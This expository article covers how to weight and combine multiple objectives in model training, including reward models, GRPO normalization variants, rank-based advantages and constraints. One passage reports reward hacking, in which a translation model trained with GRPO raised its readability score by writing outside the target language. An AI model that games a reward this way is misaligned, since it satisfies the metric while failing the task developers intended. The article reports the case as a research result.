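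Two other studies from 2025 offer ways to find good weights with less computation. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports a grid search that gave four tasks on indoor scenes the weights 1, 1, 2 and 50. AvgNorm, which sets weights automatically from the lengths of the gradients, produced very similar weights and results. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, found that well-chosen fixed weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in length, and they used measures like this to choose weights without a computationally heavy search.

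If a rule that uses no information about priorities finds nearly the same weights as a grid search, then most of the search was correcting for differences in units. Invariance can make that part of the tuning unnecessary. On these benchmarks, researchers usually want every task to do about equally well, so the weights were needed for little else.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Language models raise the same problem in a different form, because developers often train them on several rewards at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Many of these rewards come from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

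probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A link function turns a difference in reward into a probability. Suppose people prefer response A to some reference response 90 percent of the time, and response B to the same reference 99 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula puts A's reward 2.20 above the reference and B's 4.60 above it. If we use the normal distribution as the link function instead, the differences are 1.28 and 2.33. B's lead over the reference is 2.09 times A's under Bradley–Terry and 1.82 times A's under the normal distribution. Both models fit these choices perfectly and rank the responses in the same order, but no affine transformation turns one set of rewards into the other.

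*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a more general model, as a special case that requires particular assumptions about how rewards are distributed. More data could test these assumptions, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the comparisons used to train reward models are extremely sparse. Even with the right link function, the reward reflects how consistently people prefer a response, not how much better it is. For example, nearly everyone may prefer a response with one spelling mistake corrected, even though the correction makes it only slightly better.

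The formula also leaves the zero point open. Adding any number to the rewards of all responses to one prompt has no effect on the predicted choices. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, remove this ambiguity by comparing each response with a reference for the same prompt. They replace the reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

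which is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. Any link function that fits these probabilities gives the same u.

The transformation changes which improvements matter. A standard training setup raises a response's probability in proportion to eᵘ. If one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, training on raw rewards boosts the second ten times as much as the first, but training on transformed rewards boosts it only 1.01 times as much.

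Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, as in Bastianello and LiCalzi's interpretation of the Nash solution. Suppose one response beats its helpfulness and harmlessness references 90 percent of the time each, while another beats them 45 and 99 percent of the time, respectively. The raw rewards have the same sum for both responses. But the product of the probabilities is 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second, so the transformed sum favours the first, more balanced response. If people judge the two qualities independently, the product is the probability that a response is good in both respects.

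In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformed sum gave better results than the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. However, they note that the reference now plays the role of the weight. Suppose one response is 2 points above the helpfulness reference and level with the harmlessness reference, and another is the reverse. The two responses tie, but if we raise the helpfulness reference by 1 point, the rule favours the more helpful one by a factor of about 1.5. For one experiment, Wang and colleagues set a higher reference for helpfulness because the best raw weighting had also favoured it, so they still did some tuning.

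### Normalizing each reward

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

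Because GRPO adds the rewards first, the ones that vary most have the most influence. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO implicitly weights each standardized reward by its standard deviation. If readability scores have three times the standard deviation of accuracy scores, readability gets three times the weight.

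Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, reverse the order. They standardize each reward within the group and then add:

advantage = (R₁ − mean of R₁)/(standard deviation of R₁) + … + (R_K − mean of R_K)/(standard deviation of R_K).

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same sum in *GDPO*, with optional weights, and then normalize it again across all the prompts in a batch. They emphasize a different benefit, that the method keeps distinctions GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses, there are two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response fails both tests. GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 and the other −0.71, whether the better one passes one test or both. GDPO doubles the advantages when the better one passes both.

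The table shows results from both papers. The translation results are for a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, and the maths results for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | Each reward standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Japanese translations | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Readability of the translations | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| How often a judge model preferred the result to the untrained model's | 50% | 35.6% | 68.8% |
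| Correct answers to AIME competition problems | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

With GRPO, the translation model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Japanese at all. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7 percent of the GRPO model's outputs were in another language, compared with 5.6 percent under MO-GRPO. On maths, GDPO's advantage was smaller for larger models, and GRPO was slightly ahead on some tests.

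Standardizing rewards does not settle how to resolve a real conflict between them. Ichihara and colleagues also trained models on a quality score that favoured long responses and a reward for staying close to a target length. With MO-GRPO, both scores barely changed. They consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but someone who cared mainly about quality might prefer GRPO's result. If two rewards are perfectly negatively correlated, they cancel out after standardization, and the model learns nothing from either.

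A weight on a standardized reward also has no predictable effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. At the three higher weights, the model learned to keep answers short before it learned to get them right, because keeping them short was so much easier.

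Rewarding short answers only if they were correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect under this condition. The condition gives short correct answers an extra reward and short wrong answers none, which no weight on a separate length reward can do.

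Standardizing within each group can also exaggerate small differences. If 15 of 16 responses pass a test, the one that fails is almost four standard deviations below the average, even if the test is trivial. Another option is to measure each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, so that the scales stay fixed while the model changes. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical model trained this way. Ichihara and colleagues got nearly as good results with fixed values as with MO-GRPO, but they warn that values measured on one kind of text may not suit another.

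### From standard deviations to ranks

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels only affine changes. Suppose three responses have the rewards below. The last three columns show the sum of the two standardized rewards, the same sum after we square the first reward, and the sum of ranks, which squaring doesn't change.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Standardized sum | After squaring | Sum of ranks |
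|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.20 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 4 |

At first, all three responses are tied. After squaring, training discourages B, the balanced response, although each reward ranks the responses as before.

Pass-or-fail rewards are an exception. They have only two possible values, so every increasing change is equivalent to an affine one, and standardizing is enough. Roth and Malouf used the same fact to measure utility with lottery tickets.

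For other rewards, ranks give full ordinal invariance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO, which uses only the order of the rewards in each group because reward models learn from comparisons. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) gives a formula for turning ranks into advantages:

advantage = Φ⁻¹((rank − ½)/N),

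where N is the size of the group and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. Tied responses get the same advantage. In a group of eight without ties, the best response always gets 1.53 and the worst −1.53, so one huge reward cannot dominate.

As with other percentile methods, the outcome depends on the sample, which here is the model's own responses and changes as the model learns. Ranking also discards how bad the worst response is, so a slightly clumsy answer and dangerous medical advice both get −1.53 if they come last in their groups. A language model is in effect a lottery over responses, and we can't work out from a ranking alone how much risk of a terrible response to accept.

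Bai and colleagues used a method for LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan, that keeps some information about the gaps between rewards but compresses large gaps with a logarithm. It is less sensitive to outliers than standardizing, but a nonaffine change to the rewards can still affect it.

### Duplicates, trivial objectives and hard limits

Even a fully invariant rule depends on the list of objectives. If we list Ann twice when she and Ben divide a good, Nash's rule maximizes x²(1 − x), where x is Ann's share, which rises from one half to two thirds. Nash-MTL also favors a duplicated task. If two tasks have gradients at right angles, each improves at 71 percent of the fastest possible rate. Listing the first task twice changes the rates to 82 and 58 percent. The sum of unit gradients and the sum of standardized rewards also count a duplicated objective twice. Duplicates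 don't affect rules that depend only on the worst-off party, such as fallback bargaining.

Exact copies are easy to spot, but partial overlap is common. A developer might use three safety classifiers and one measure of style, and so count safety three times without meaning to. Bai and colleagues try to correct for overlap by "whitening" the rewards, transforming them so they are no longer correlated. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses the correlations between rewards to adjust the strength of the combined signal, without letting rewards with large scales dominate the adjustment.

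Whitening corrects for duplicates only in part. If two rewards have equal variance and correlation ρ, whitening them and adding the results gives

(A₁ + A₂)/√(1 + ρ).

As ρ approaches 1, the pair's combined influence falls from 2 to about 1.41, still more than the 1 that a single independent reward would have. The formula also shows that whitening does not change the balance within the pair. Three of the four kinds of task that Bai and colleagues used had only two rewards, so with equal variances whitening could affect only the strength of the signal in those tasks. A correlation also does not prove that two objectives are duplicates. Accurate answers may tend to be helpful, but a developer can have separate reasons to want both.

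A symmetric rule also gives a trivial objective as much influence as a vital one. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method and give safety and style as an example. Fixing this requires weights again, to express how important each objective is. Invariance at least makes those weights easier to interpret, since they no longer also convert units.

Some requirements do not fit into a weighted trade-off. If a system must answer within 100 milliseconds, extra accuracy cannot make up for a slower answer. The engineer should first exclude every option that breaks the limit and then look for a compromise among the rest. This is compatible with ordinal invariance, because the limit excludes the same options if we record time on a logarithmic scale. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for responses that were not in Chinese, the share of such responses under GRPO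 fell from 68.7 to 1.2 percent. However, a penalty only approximates a limit, and 1.2 percent may be too many.

### Choosing a method

An engineer with several objectives can take these decisions in order:

1. Turn requirements that allow no trade-off into constraints. Decide whether each one applies to every single output or only to the average.
2. Look for objectives that measure the same thing. Merge them, or divide one objective's importance among them.
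3. Check whether the remaining objectives share a meaningful unit, such as money or the same loss on different data. If they do, add them with weights that state importance. An invariant rule would throw away useful information.
4. If the units differ but there are only two or three objectives and training is cheap, tune the weights by grid search. Tune the learning rate too, and decide in advance how to score the results. If every weighting neglects some objective, the balanced compromises may be out of reach, and a bargaining rule is worth trying.
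5. If a search is too expensive and the scales differ mainly in their zero and unit, normalize each objective. Measure its mean and spread once if they are likely to stay stable, and keep updating them if they are not.
6. If the shape of a scale is also arbitrary, use an invariant rule. Ranks suit choices among finished models or sampled responses. Rules based on gradient directions, such as DiBS-MTL, suit losses that a network minimizes directly. If rare disasters matter, deal with them through a constraint, since ranks conceal their size.
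7. Start with equal importance and look at the results in their original units, such as metres of error or the percentage of correct answers. If the balance is wrong, adjust the importance of one objective at a time. If that has little effect, check whether one objective is much easier than the others, and consider rewarding it only when the harder one succeeds.
8. Test the program by replacing one loss with an increasing function of it and training again with the same random seed. If the result changes by more than rounding errors can explain, the program is not as invariant as the formula, and the engineer is still tuning a scale without knowing it.
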